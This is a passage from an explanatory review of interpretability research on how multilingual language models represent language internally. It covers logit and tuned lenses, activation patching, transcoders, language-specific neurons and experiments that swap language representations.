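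*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) compared a smaller version of Aya with Llama 3.1 and a Chinese adaptation of Llama-2 on 54 translation tasks, tracking 13 languages at every layer. In translation from English into Chinese, the readings from Llama 3.1 were mainly English until the last layers, and those from the Chinese adaptation were mainly Chinese. In Aya, several languages had noticeable probabilities between layers 20 and 27, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target.

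Across all tasks, Aya's readings differed significantly from Llama's for 8 of the 13 languages. The output language affected the readings for 12 languages, while the input language affected them for only 7. This suggests that the lens partly detects preparation for the output. English had the highest probabilities even in Aya, so balanced training weakens the English reading but doesn't remove it.

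### What other probes find

All of these results on latent language come from the logit lens. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compares the plain lens with two alternatives, across up to 12 models and 27 languages, to test whether other probes give the same results.

The tuned lens corrects for the fact that a model may use different directions for the same information at different layers. For each layer, researchers train a matrix A and a vector b that turn the layer's activations into an estimate of the final ones. They then apply the unembedding matrix as before:

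p = softmax(W_U (A h + b))

The Gaussian mixture does not use the vocabulary. For each layer, Bayazit and colleagues collected activations from text in each language and fitted a bell-shaped distribution to them, described by an average and a spread. They then calculated the probability that a new activation h belongs to language ℓ:

q(ℓ) = N_ℓ(h) / (sum of N_k(h) over all languages k)

Here N_ℓ(h) is the height of language ℓ's distribution at h. The result is high if h is in a region where activations are common for that language and rare for other languages.

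In a test with single-word translations, the plain lens reproduced the earlier findings. English was still a strong competitor in Llama-2 even when neither the source nor the target was English. It was weaker in Aya and weakest in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. The researchers then tested exam questions in ten languages other than English. For the two lenses, they generated short continuations from the intermediate layers and used a separate program to identify their language. The plain lens gave much more English than in the single-word test, whereas the tuned lens and the mixture favoured the language of the question. The plain lens and the mixture differed most clearly between the middle of the network and three quarters of the way through, especially in models with moderate multilingual ability such as Llama 3.1.

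The two results against English do not outweigh the one in favour, because each method may be biased towards the result it gave. Training pushes the tuned lens to reproduce the final prediction, which is usually in the language of the question. *Do Llamas Work in English?* avoided the tuned lens because it could erase the detour the researchers were looking for. The mixture learns from activations grouped by input language, so the part of an activation that records the input language will pull the mixture's answer towards that language. The plain lens may lean towards English because English words are easy to reach from many concepts, as in the example with "flower".

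An activation can therefore lie in one language's cluster and decode as another language. For example, if the third number is usually near 5 for Chinese text and near −5 for English text, the mixture will assign the middle-layer activation (2, 0, 5) to Chinese almost with certainty. The lens still gives "flower" 88%, because the third number doesn't affect its scores. Neither result is wrong, because the probes use different parts of the activation to measure different things. The mixture estimates which language's text usually produces such activations, while the lens shows which words the activation is closest to producing.

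The mixture did not always assign activations to the language of the question either. In Aya, it assigned many to English over a limited range of layers. In Apertus, almost all the activations it did not assign to the language of the question went to languages other than English. In OLMo-2, which was trained mainly on English, the languages' clusters stayed separate at nearly every layer, even though the model's lens readings leaned towards English.

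Bayazit and colleagues also followed OLMo-2 and Apertus through training, from about 210 billion tokens to 4 trillion. At each stage, they measured how often the mixture and the plain lens chose the same language. Agreement stayed low in both models, so the disagreement does not seem to result from incomplete training. Neither the subject of the questions nor the later training that turns a model into an assistant made much difference, although the researchers had expected that training to increase the English readings.

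They could not say which probe was right, because nobody has an independent record of a model's latent language to check the probes against. Their main results cover models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the reasoning models in which users noticed language switches. They also made no interventions, so their results don't show that the models use the information the probes detect. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) also raises this common caveat about probes.

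### When activations point the same way

The mixture has a further weakness because the activations in many models are anisotropic, meaning they point in similar directions. Even unrelated activations then have a high cosine similarity, and a few directions account for most of the variation. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) tested how anisotropy affects four measures of how much a model shares between languages. They used 21 models from five families, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. At the layers where sharing peaked, the average cosine similarity between random activations ranged from 0.86 to 0.99.

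One of the four measures uses a Gaussian mixture to count how often a token's activation fits another language's distribution better than its own language's. Before fitting, the method keeps only the directions of greatest variance, enough to cover 98% of the total. This step can discard the information about language. Suppose that one number in the activations has a standard deviation of 100, and that language changes another number with a standard deviation of 5. The variances are 10,000 and 25, so the first number covers 99.8% of the total and the method discards the second, which carries the language.

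Something similar happened in real models. In every model for which the mixture indicated a lot of sharing, the 98% rule had kept only two directions at the peak layer, out of as many as 5,120. Holmström and colleagues then trained classifiers to identify the language from different parts of the activations at these layers. A classifier using the kept directions did no better than chance, while one using the discarded directions was right 96% to 99% of the time. The mixture showed no difference between the languages because the rule had removed the directions that distinguish them.

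The mixture also failed to detect sharing in XGLM, a multilingual family whose activations vary in thousands of directions. It gave one XGLM model a score of 0.03, the same as a model trained almost entirely on English. But when the researchers trained both models on tasks in English and tested them in other languages, XGLM averaged 55% accuracy and the other model 41%. A measure based on each token's five nearest neighbours in the full space predicted accuracy in the other languages much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 compared with 0.52 for the mixture. It was the only one of the four measures whose correlation remained after the researchers controlled for model size, model family and the choice of task.

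These measure sharing, not latent language, so the test does not directly refute the results of Bayazit and colleagues. But their mixture uses the same 98% rule, on models that Holmström and colleagues did not examine. If the rule discards information about language at some layers, the mixture would have little basis for choosing between languages there, and this could look like languages mixing. That might explain some of the mixing that Bayazit and colleagues found in the early and middle layers. It is less likely to explain the high probabilities that the mixture gave to the question's language in later layers, since the mixture could not have identified that language from directions with no information about it.

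Even at the layers where these models shared most between languages, the classifiers could identify the language of the text almost perfectly from the activations. A single token's activation in a middle layer can therefore represent a shared concept, lie close to an English word and encode that the text is Japanese.

### What "thinks in English" can mean

Interventions can help where the probes disagree. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) took sentences that the 34-layer model Gemma-3-4B translated well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the activation at the last token of the prompt from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time. In six of their comparisons, the successful run translated into English and the failing run into another language. Copying had almost no effect before layer 15. At layers 15 and 16 it began to switch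 the output to English, and an activation from an unrelated sentence did this just as well as one from the same sentence. The activation from the same sentence gave a better translation than activations from other sentences only from layer 17 onward.

The signal for English therefore took effect slightly before the content did, and did not depend on it. This is hard to reconcile with a model that first works out an English translation and then converts it, because English and the content should then arrive together. It fits better with a general default towards English that later layers can override. Qian and Scherrer found that a specific language other than English took effect only around layer 24, and they report the same order of stages in two other models. However, the English signal in these six comparisons came from runs that were meant to produce English, so the switch shows where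 such a signal can act but does not by itself show that a translation from French into Chinese passes through English.

There is good evidence that the models researchers have tested with the logit lens "think in English" in one sense: when a model is trained mostly on English, its middle layers lie closer to English words than to words of other languages. None of these studies supports the stronger claim that a model composes English sentences internally and translates them, and the missing articles and prepositions count against it. English may also influence which answer the model reaches, which would be more important. The steering results and the school-year question suggest this, but both have other explanations.

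Under any of these meanings, a reader can't infer the latent language from the output language. When the output was Chinese, the lens readings were English in Llama-2's middle layers and partly Japanese in LLM-jp. In the counting problem that begins in English and continues in Chinese, the middle layers of a model trained mostly on English could well be closer to English words throughout.

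## Can the output language be changed without changing the content?

For simple tasks, the output language can mostly be changed without changing the content. Researchers made Llama-2 translate a word into Italian instead of Chinese, without changing which word it translated, by copying a single activation from one prompt to another. The feature swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku gave similar evidence for pairs of opposites. A change of output language therefore does not by itself show that the content has changed. These experiments show that the language can change alone, but not whether it does when a model switches unasked. Language and content are also harder to separate in some models, between related languages, and over longer stretches of text.

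### Lemon in Italian

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, patched activations in the 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2. Each of their prompts lists five words with their translations, gives a sixth word, and stops after the opening quotation mark of the sixth translation. The experiment needs two such prompts, a source and a target. In the source prompt, the sixth word is German for "book" and the translations are in Italian, so the right answer is *libro*. In the target prompt, the sixth word is French for "lemon" and the translations are in Chinese, so the right answer is 柠檬.

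The researchers ran the source prompt and saved the activation at its last token, the quotation mark, after one chosen layer. They then ran the target prompt, overwrote the activation at the same place and layer with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish. They repeated this for every layer and averaged the results over 200 pairs of prompts. The most probable answer depended on the layer:

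| Layer of the copied activation | Answer to the target prompt | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 (lemon, in Chinese) | Nothing |
| 12–16 | *limone* (lemon, in Italian) | The language |
| 17–31 | *libro* (book, in Italian) | The language and the word |

The middle row is the most important. By layer 12, the activation at the quotation mark encodes that the answer should be in Italian, but attention has not yet brought in the word to be translated. The target prompt's activations at the French word still represent a lemon. Later layers retrieve that concept and combine it with the copied instruction to write Italian.

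A further test supports this account of the early layers. Dumas and colleagues made source prompts from random words in random languages, so the examples didn't indicate an output language. Copying the activation from such a prompt did no damage up to layer 11. Up to that layer, the activation at the quotation mark seems to encode only that a translation belongs there.

This experiment separates language from concept mainly through timing. The output still meant "lemon" because the copied activation did not yet include the concept of a book, so the result doesn't tell us whether a model stores a concept separately from its language once both are present. Dumas and colleagues therefore considered two explanations. Either the model represents the concept independently of the language, or it always represents a language-specific concept, such as "book" in German or "book" in French, and has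 a separate procedure for translating between each pair of languages.

### A book averaged over five languages

To distinguish these explanations, the researchers moved the patch from the quotation mark to the word being translated. They copied the activations at the last token of the German word for "book" into the position of the French word for "lemon", at a chosen layer and every layer after it. When the copying started at any layer from 0 to 15, the model answered with the Chinese word for "book", so the researchers could also change the content while keeping the language. When it started at layer 16 or later, the model answered with the Chinese word for "lemon", because it had already moved the original concept to the final position.

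Both explanations allow for this result, since a model with a separate procedure for each pair could simply translate a German book into Chinese. The researchers therefore replaced the single source prompt with five. These gave the word for "book" in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and asked for it in five different languages. The researchers averaged the five activations and inserted the average into the target prompt. If each activation is the sum of a concept and a language offset, then:

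average = concept + average of the five language offsets

Averaging the activations across languages preserves the concept. Suppose that the activations for "book" are (3, 1, 2) in German, (3, 1, −1) in Spanish and (3, 1, −1) in Russian. Their average is (3, 1, 0), which keeps the first two numbers, the ones that represent a book. If each language instead used its own direction, say (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), the average would be (1, 1, 1), which doesn't represent a book in any of the three languages, so averaging should make the translation worse.

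Averaging over source prompts in different languages improved the translation, raising the probability of the Chinese word for "book" above its level with a single source prompt. Averaging over five different lists of examples for the same two languages did not help in this way, so the improvement came from the variety of languages. Dumas and colleagues compare this to a majority vote, in which errors specific to one language cancel out. They found the same improvement in five other models, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 and Aya-23-8B.

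This is good evidence that the model is not limited to using a concept in the form that one language gives it, but it is not quite decisive. In the example with separate directions, three translation procedures could each respond weakly to the average and still all favour the same Chinese word. A second test makes that explanation less likely. The researchers inserted averaged activations into prompts that call for a dictionary definition, and the model's definitions were about as close to the real ones as when it saw the word itself, or slightly closer. A procedure for translating German words into Chinese would not obviously help the model write definitions.

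The language-only swap doesn't work equally well in every model. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B, the range of layers where it produced the original word in the new language was much less distinct. Dumas and colleagues suggest that these models may compute the language and the concept at overlapping stages. The order in which the two appear may also vary with the task. Dumas and colleagues note that parallel work on factual questions found that the concept appeared before the language, and Qian and Scherrer found the same order in Gemma when the output was in a specific language other than English.

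All the words in these experiments are also easy to picture. Dumas and colleagues say they did not test concepts tied to one language, such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods. Some languages probably lack an equally good word for whatever a model represents in such cases.

### Features near the output

Patching moves a whole activation, so it does not show which part of it carries the language. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, looked for that part with a tool that Anthropic also used on Claude. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs an activation, a transcoder takes the input to a feed-forward block and predicts the block's output, using a small number of active features in between. In a cross-layer transcoder, features found at one layer also help to predict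 the outputs of all later layers. If h is the input to the block at layer ℓ, the features there are:

z(ℓ) = ReLU(W h + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most features are inactive at any moment. The predicted output at layer k is the sum of contributions from the features at every layer up to k, plus a constant. Researchers can then calculate how strongly each feature influences later ones and draw the result as a graph from the prompt to the next word.

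Harrasse and colleagues trained small models from scratch on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the text, and the other four languages shared the rest equally. One more model had no English at all. For each feature, they counted how often it was active in each language, converted the counts into shares p, and computed the entropy:

H = −(sum of p log p over the five languages)

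The rescaled H is 0 for a feature active in only one language and 1 for a feature equally active in all five. A feature whose activity is split evenly between French and German would score about 0.43.

In the 12-layer models, the scores were low in the first layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end, whatever the share of English. The model without English had the same pattern, with its peak at layers 5 and 6, so sharing features across languages in the middle layers does not depend on having English as a common reference point. It may depend on depth, because the pattern did not appear in models with only four layers. The graphs for individual prompts agreed with the scores. To complete "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four", the models used multilingual groups of features in the middle layers. To complete "It was a piece", which needs a preposition, they relied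 mostly on language-specific features.

A few features in the last layers matter most for the output language. Some of them are active on more than half of all tokens in their language. Harrasse and colleagues set the late features for one language to zero and added those for another, using values from a translated prompt. The word in the new language then rose substantially in the model's ranking of possible next words, but to get it to first place they usually had to change more features or search for the right strength. The paper's conclusion that such interventions "reliably shift" the output language is therefore true of the ranking but somewhat overstates the effect on what the models would write.

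These models are tiny, with at most 178 million parameters, although the same pattern of sharing appeared in a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama. The transcoders also miss part of the computation, because the researchers stopped training them once they explained more than 70% of the variation in the blocks' outputs.

The mixture of training languages affected how well the shared part worked in each language. The languages that dominated a mixture had fewer of the very frequent late features, which suggests that English acts as a default that needs less signalling. In the 90% English models, prompts such as "The opposite of 'men' is" activated a group of features for men and women in English, but in Arabic that group was missing and the model gave the wrong answer. Artificially adding the group corrected the answer. The model had difficulty partly because the vocabulary splits Arabic words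 into many small pieces, which the first layers have to reassemble. Prompting a model in a language it has learned poorly can therefore keep it from reaching the shared content at all.

Harrasse and colleagues also report that 77% to 84% of the features specific to other languages are specific to English too, depending on the mixture. This result is hard to interpret because they call a feature specific to a language only if at least half of the text sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature could meet this condition for two languages only if exactly half of those sequences were in each, so the percentages must measure something other than what the definition describes.

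### Neurons that respond to one language

Researchers had looked for language-specific parts of models before transcoders were available. *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) applied a similar entropy measure to individual neurons and selected those active mainly for one or two languages. Switching off the neurons for a language greatly reduced the model's ability to write in it, but also its ability to understand it, so the method did not cleanly separate writing from understanding. Many of the neurons that respond to French text presumably help the model read French, and removing them damages the content of a French question before the model chooses a language for the answer.

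*How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024) found that languages of the same family share more of these neurons, and its experiments suggest that the shared neurons are not responsible for general understanding and reasoning. Altering the neurons for Spanish may therefore also affect French, but would not necessarily damage the model's reasoning.

Later work found better ways to steer the output language with language-specific neurons. Kojima and colleagues showed in 2024 that intervening on these neurons can change the output language, according to *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025). *Language Arithmetics* (2025) added to the neurons' activity, which often produced text in the desired language and improved performance on several multilingual tasks. However, its limitations section notes that the quality and fluency of such forced output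 remain underexplored, especially for languages with little training text. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) used sparse-autoencoder features instead of neurons, strengthening those for the target language and weakening those for English.

*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) comes closest to changing the output language without changing the content. It identifies "Type-2" neurons, which seem to move activations towards the output language. Switching off the top 1,000 of them produced some answers that were in a different language but still fitted the question. The new language tended to be close to the old one, for example English instead of Italian, or Chinese instead of Japanese. Other answers mixed two languages. These changes appeared only in a subset of the samples, so they don't show that the content usually survives. The effect also depends heavily on which neurons are switched off. Switching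 off the top 1,000 neurons of a different kind (Type-1) made Llama-3-8B produce gibberish in every language.

No single neuron seems to control a model's output language. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports several neurons that perfectly distinguished Arabic from the other languages, but none that controlled the output language by itself. The neurons were numerous and spread through the model, and many may handle only a subtask, such as producing one part of speech in one language.

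### Retraining the last layers

In ordinary use, a model often gives the right answer in the wrong language. *LINGUAMAP* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) measured output language and answer quality separately. It defines language consistency as the share of all responses that are in the intended language, and task performance as how well the model answers, regardless of language.

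The researchers tested Alibaba's Qwen-3-32B on general knowledge questions in six languages. When the whole prompt was in the language of the question, consistency averaged 45% and accuracy 52%. When only the instructions were in English, consistency fell to 8% and accuracy rose to 61%. On primary-school mathematics, the same change reduced consistency from 66% to 7% and accuracy from 67% to 57%. The output language can therefore change for most answers with a fairly small effect on accuracy, which sometimes improves. However, the test doesn't isolate the effect of output language, because the language of the instructions also changed and the model may follow English instructions more easily.

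Tamo and colleagues applied the logit lens to every layer to find where the output language is determined. In Qwen-3-32B, English dominated until layer 55, near the end of the network, after which the intended language became more probable. With mixed prompts, the intended language never fully recovered. The lens itself may be biased towards English, however. They also report that activations for the same question in English and in Spanish or French had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 from layer 6 to layer 55. This is weaker evidence of shared content than it looks, because Holmström and colleagues found similar values between unrelated activations in other models.

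A training experiment provides firmer evidence. The researchers retrained only the last two layers of Qwen-3-32B, using about 2,000 correctly answered questions on business subjects, with reasoning in the language of the question. They then tested the model on other subjects and compared it with a version in which they had retrained randomly selected layers. Each cell in the table gives language consistency, then task performance, for prompts with English instructions.

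| Test | Before training | Last two layers retrained | Random layers retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% / 61% | 100% / 74% | 98% / 2% |
| Mathematics | 7% / 57% | 99% / 85% | 54% / 0% |
| Finding answers in a passage | 11% / 53% | 100% / 54% | 98% / 1% |

Retraining the last two layers almost completely fixed the output language without harming performance. Retraining random layers often fixed the language too, but the model lost nearly all ability to do the task. This is a further reason not to judge the content by the language.

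Tamo and colleagues retrained only the last two layers, so for a given prompt the earlier layers must compute exactly the same activations as before. This guaranteed their later finding that the middle layers still represented questions in different languages similarly, which they treat as evidence that the retraining did not affect those layers. It also makes the experiment more relevant to the question of internal state. If the model began its answer in English before the training and in Japanese afterwards, everything it had computed before the last two layers was identical in both cases. Activations in the earlier layers would differ only from the next token onward, once the text itself was different.

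The experiment still changed more than the language. Accuracy in mathematics rose by almost 28 percentage points, so the last layers must have learned something besides which language to use. They may have learned to write out the reasoning step by step, as in the training examples, or to put the answer in the expected form. When the prompt included a wrong answer in English, the method barely improved task performance on the passage questions (from 16% to 18%), even though consistency rose from 42% to 98%.

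### Token scores and whole answers

Changing the activations directly may clearly affect one word and still fail to control a whole answer. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied this for all 28 pairs of eight European languages, in three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. For each pair, they took words with the same meaning, subtracted one word's row in the unembedding matrix from the other's, and averaged the differences to get a direction from one language to the other, such as from English to French.

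If languages are separable, moving along one such direction should not affect an unrelated one. Ordinary angles can hide this, because some directions vary far more than others across the vocabulary. Marinov and colleagues therefore divide out the variation with an adjusted product of two vectors u and v:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows, which gives how much each coordinate varies and how much each pair of coordinates varies together. Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, with variances of 100 and 1 and no correlation. The directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) are almost identical by ordinary cosine, which is 0.98. Their adjusted product is 100/100 − 1/1 = 0, so they are at right angles after the correction.

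The directions for most language pairs with no language in common were nearly at right angles. The researchers acknowledge that many directions in such large spaces are nearly at right angles anyway, which makes this result less impressive. The exceptions are more informative because they follow known relationships between languages. For example, French and Spanish texts separated along the direction from Italian to Portuguese, as well as along directions that involve French or Spanish. Directions involving German overlapped with one for capital letters, probably because German capitalises its nouns. A push towards German could therefore also make capitals more likely, a side effect unrelated to meaning.

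The researchers then added language directions to the models' activations. The scores of words in the target language rose fairly steadily as the researchers increased the strength, but the directions gave only limited control over generated text, and their effect on it depended heavily on the context and on how words split into tokens. A large rise in a word's score can still leave the word unlikely to be chosen. Suppose a French word has a probability of 1%, and the intervention raises the logarithm of its odds by 2. This multiplies the odds by about 7.4, but the probability is still only about 7%, so the model will usually write the English word. Even when the model starts a French word, it has to choose French again at the next token, so it can make a mistake partway through a word of several tokens.

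Marinov and colleagues tried only a limited range of layers and strengths, and all eight languages use the Latin alphabet. Their result shows that a change in token scores is not enough to establish control over the language of a whole answer, and this also applies to the small models that Harrasse and colleagues studied. Others have achieved such control, as the work on neurons and on the last layers shows.

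An intervention that controls the language of a whole answer may also change its content. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026) cites evidence that steering in general can make text less coherent, add repetition and false statements, and harm unrelated abilities. It also gives an example in which steering produced the intended behaviour but made the reasoning shallower. This evidence isn't specific to language steering, but if language steering has similar effects, a grader who checks only whether the final answer is correct could miss them. The tests by Dumas and colleagues cover single words and short definitions, and those by Tamo and colleagues score answers. These tests make it plausible that the model in the counting example could have reached the same answer entirely in English. It is harder to say whether it would have taken the same steps, because neither group compared the reasoning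 line by line.

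## Can a model represent one language and write in another?

A model can, in a limited sense, represent one language and write in another. Researchers gave a model a Spanish passage and altered one representation of the passage's language so that it indicated French. When asked, the model named the language as French, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. An unchanged output language therefore does not show that the represented language is unchanged. However, the edit affected only a small part of the activations, and the rest could still encode that the passage was in Spanish.

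### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They first needed to find the direction that stands for "Spanish" in the middle layers. The logit lens is unreliable there because it ignores everything the later layers do to an activation. Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, estimates what those layers usually do.

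Suppose that we slightly increase one number in an activation at a middle layer. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activation at that token. It also alters the final activations at later tokens, because attention carries information forward. For small changes the effect is roughly proportional to the change. A table called a Jacobian matrix records how much each final number moves per unit of change in each earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these matrices over a thousand samples of ordinary text, and over the current and all later positions in each sample:

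J = E[∂h_final / ∂h_layer]

Here E stands for the average. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J and then score the vocabulary as usual:

p = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

The norm is the rescaling step that the model applies before the unembedding matrix. If J left every activation unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

Averaging removes effects that depend on one text. Suppose a direction changes the score of "Spanish" by 3, 2 and 4 in three texts, and the score of "table" by 6, −5 and −1. The averages are 3 and 0, so the lens links the direction to "Spanish", even though the direction affected "table" more in the first text. Because the average includes later positions, the lens can also pick up words that the model is not about to write. For example, a model reading a Spanish story is unlikely to write "Spanish" next, but it may write the word later if someone asks about the story.

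In Sonnet 4.5, the readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. After that, they tend to be words for concepts related to the text, until the last few layers, where they show the next word. Gurnee and colleagues also tried the tuned lens and found that it tends to show the final answer too early and miss the steps before it. This supports the earlier decision in *Do Llamas Work in English?* not to use it.

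### Exchanging "Spanish" for "French"

The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction. To swap two words, the researchers calculate how much of each word's direction an activation contains and exchange the two amounts. If the activation h contains an amount a of the direction v_S for "Spanish" and an amount b of the direction v_F for "French", then:

h (after the swap) = h + (b − a)·v_S + (a − b)·v_F

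Suppose activations have three numbers, with v_S = (1, 0, 0) and v_F = (0, 1, 0). The activation (4, 1, 7) contains 4 of "Spanish" and 1 of "French", and the swap turns it into (1, 4, 7). A later part of the model that compares the first two numbers will now measure more French than Spanish, while a part that uses only the third number will be unaffected. Real lens directions are not exactly at right angles, so the researchers find a and b by a standard fitting method, but the swap still leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

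They also used such a swap on the Chinese prompt for the opposite of 小 (small). In the middle layers, the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer 大 (big) and the word "Chinese". Swapping "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to 长 (long). This matches the results of the feature swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It also shows that the model can represent the name of the output language separately from the English words for the content.

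### Four tasks on one passage

In the main experiment, the researchers used short passages whose language was obvious but never named. The four kinds of task were naming the language, answering a question that depends on it, continuing the passage, and detecting whether the passage changes language. For the last task, they inserted a French sentence into the Spanish text. In every task, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" across the tokens of the question.

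| Task | Answer without the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | *Hola* | *Bonjour* |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language | Yes | Yes |

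Gurnee and colleagues repeated this with eight passages. When the model had to name the language or answer a question that depended on it, the answer followed the swap on "essentially every trial". The swap had little effect on continuation or detection.

Surprisingly, the model still detected the French sentence after the swap. If it had compared the name of the surrounding language with the name of the inserted one, both would have been French, and it should have answered no. It must have detected the sentence in some other way.

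The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens readings about equally often in all four kinds of task, including the two that the swap barely affected. During continuation, a probe could therefore find the name of the language, but that information had little effect on what the model wrote.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that continuing a passage is automatic and compares it to speaking grammatically without thinking about grammar. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer published on Hugging Face, concludes that the model has at least two routes for using the same fact. One lets it continue the text fluently, and another makes the language available for explicit use, such as naming it or recalling an author.

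The same distinction appears with other properties of text. When Sonnet 4.5 predicted the next word of a passage in British spelling, it correctly produced "colour", but the name of the dialect appeared at few or no positions in the lens readings. When the researchers asked about the dialect instead, the name appeared at several positions. They also studied how the model breaks text into lines of a regular width, which requires it to track the number of characters. Replacing the model's counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not change where it broke the line, but when asked how long the line was, it answered 65 instead of 46.

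A reader who saw only the continued Spanish passage could not detect the swap. Asking the model which language it is writing might not help, because its answer depends on the representation the researchers altered. The altered model would presumably write Spanish and call it French, although the researchers tested writing and naming in separate prompts. This is another reason to distrust explanations like the one the Cursor agent gave for its switch to Chinese.

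Anthropic invited the cognitive neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache to comment on the results. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they and their colleagues interpret the Spanish experiment much as Anthropic does, with the swap affecting high-level inferences but not routine prediction. They also mention a similar separation in people, whose reports about a visual illusion can be wrong while their hand movements remain accurate. They and Anthropic's researchers both relate the results to a theory of conscious access, but the language experiment does not depend on whether the model is conscious.

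### What the swap leaves unchanged

The swap exchanges only two lens directions, those for the names of the languages. Usually about 25 lens directions are active at a time, and together they account for no more than 10% of the variance in the activations. The swap does not change the directions for Spanish words such as *que*, or any information about Spanish that the lens does not capture. Gurnee and colleagues' statement that the swap overwrote the representation of the surrounding language is too strong if it implies that nothing else in the lens readings indicated Spanish.

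The location of the swap also matters, because the researchers edited the tokens of the question and may have left the activations at the passage's tokens unchanged. If so, attention could still retrieve from those activations that the text was in Spanish, and every Spanish word the model added would be further evidence. But the model also had the passage when it was asked to name the language, and there its answer followed the swap. The tasks therefore seem to rely on different information, although the experiment does not show where the information for continuing the passage is.

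Another test gives more direct evidence that information survives outside the lens directions. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 some JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. They also built a probe that distinguishes real Python from other code, and removed the part of the probe that lies along the lens directions. In this test and three similar ones, such as imagining a present-tense sentence in the past tense, the instruction usually raised the lens readings for the imagined property by several standard deviations. The probes stayed within about one standard deviation of their normal level, whereas text that really had the property moved them by three to six.

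So the lens readings can indicate one programming language while the rest of the activation represents another. The tests did not include human languages, but the Spanish passage may be a similar case, with "French" in the lens directions and Spanish almost everywhere else. If so, the model represented both languages and used one or the other depending on the task.

A swap may also have no effect because the swap itself failed. Gurnee and colleagues tested how often a single swap could change the answers to several questions about countries, months, animals and numbers. It produced the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with numbers. Failures were most common when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens readings. The language experiment has a good safeguard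 against this problem, although it used only eight passages. The same kind of swap changed the named language almost every time, and "Spanish" was about equally common in the readings for every task.

The successful swaps also call for caution, because the researchers chose the lens directions for their effect on words the model may say. The "French" direction is therefore likely to make the model say "French". The swaps that produce "Victor Hugo" and "franc" are better evidence that the model uses the language's name in further reasoning, although the "French" direction might already contain part of the direction for "Hugo". The researchers tested a similar objection on questions with an unspoken middle step, such as how many legs a web-spinning animal has. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. On such questions, swapping the middle step took effect at earlier layers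 than swapping the answer, which suggests that the middle-step swap does not work by directly inserting part of the answer.

The lens also has directions only for single tokens. It has one for "Spanish" and one for "French", but none for a language whose name takes several tokens. It also has none for a more complicated state, such as representing that the passage is in Spanish and the user wants a reply in French. The lens might show "Spanish", "French" and "reply" for that state, but not which language the reply should be in.

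### Which representation controls the output?

The edits that did change the output language, in Claude 3.5 Haiku and in the patching experiments on Llama-2, altered much more than the name of a language. Together with the Spanish experiment, they suggest that models represent a text's language in more than one way, and that the representation they use to name a language is not the main one that keeps them writing in it.

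That conclusion applies best to continuing a text. The swap did change *hola* to *bonjour*, so the named language can determine which language the model writes a word in when the task requires looking up the language. A further test would be to ask the model in English to write a new paragraph in the passage's language. The model would have to identify the language as well as write in it, and the swap might change the language of the whole paragraph.

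A broader experiment gives some support for this. At each token, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions, except those for words the model was likely to write next. Sonnet 4.5 still predicted most ordinary text much as before, but its translations became worse than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Switching to another language on request may therefore depend on these directions more than continuing in the same language does. But translation also requires the model to carry over the meaning, so the experiment does not isolate the choice of language. *J-Space* adds that stronger removals, or removals in later layers, can also make the text less coherent, so the difference between the two kinds of task is not absolute.

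The experiment also leaves open whether a model can switch its output language without changing the language it would name. The continuations stayed in Spanish, so they show only that changing the named language was not enough to cause a switch.

Outside researchers can now try such experiments on models whose weights are public. Anthropic has released code for the lens, and Neuronpedia has published ready-made lenses for dozens of open models. According to the introduction to the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internals of language models, has replicated some of the paper's findings on an open model. *J-Space* applied the lens to Gemma-3-4B with a prompt about the animal that spins webs. The word "spiders" appeared at layer 21 of 34 and ranked first at layers 22 to 24, whereas the logit lens showed "spider" only after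 layer 26. This is evidence that the lens can read a much smaller model, but the example did not include a language swap.

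## Why do models change language unasked?

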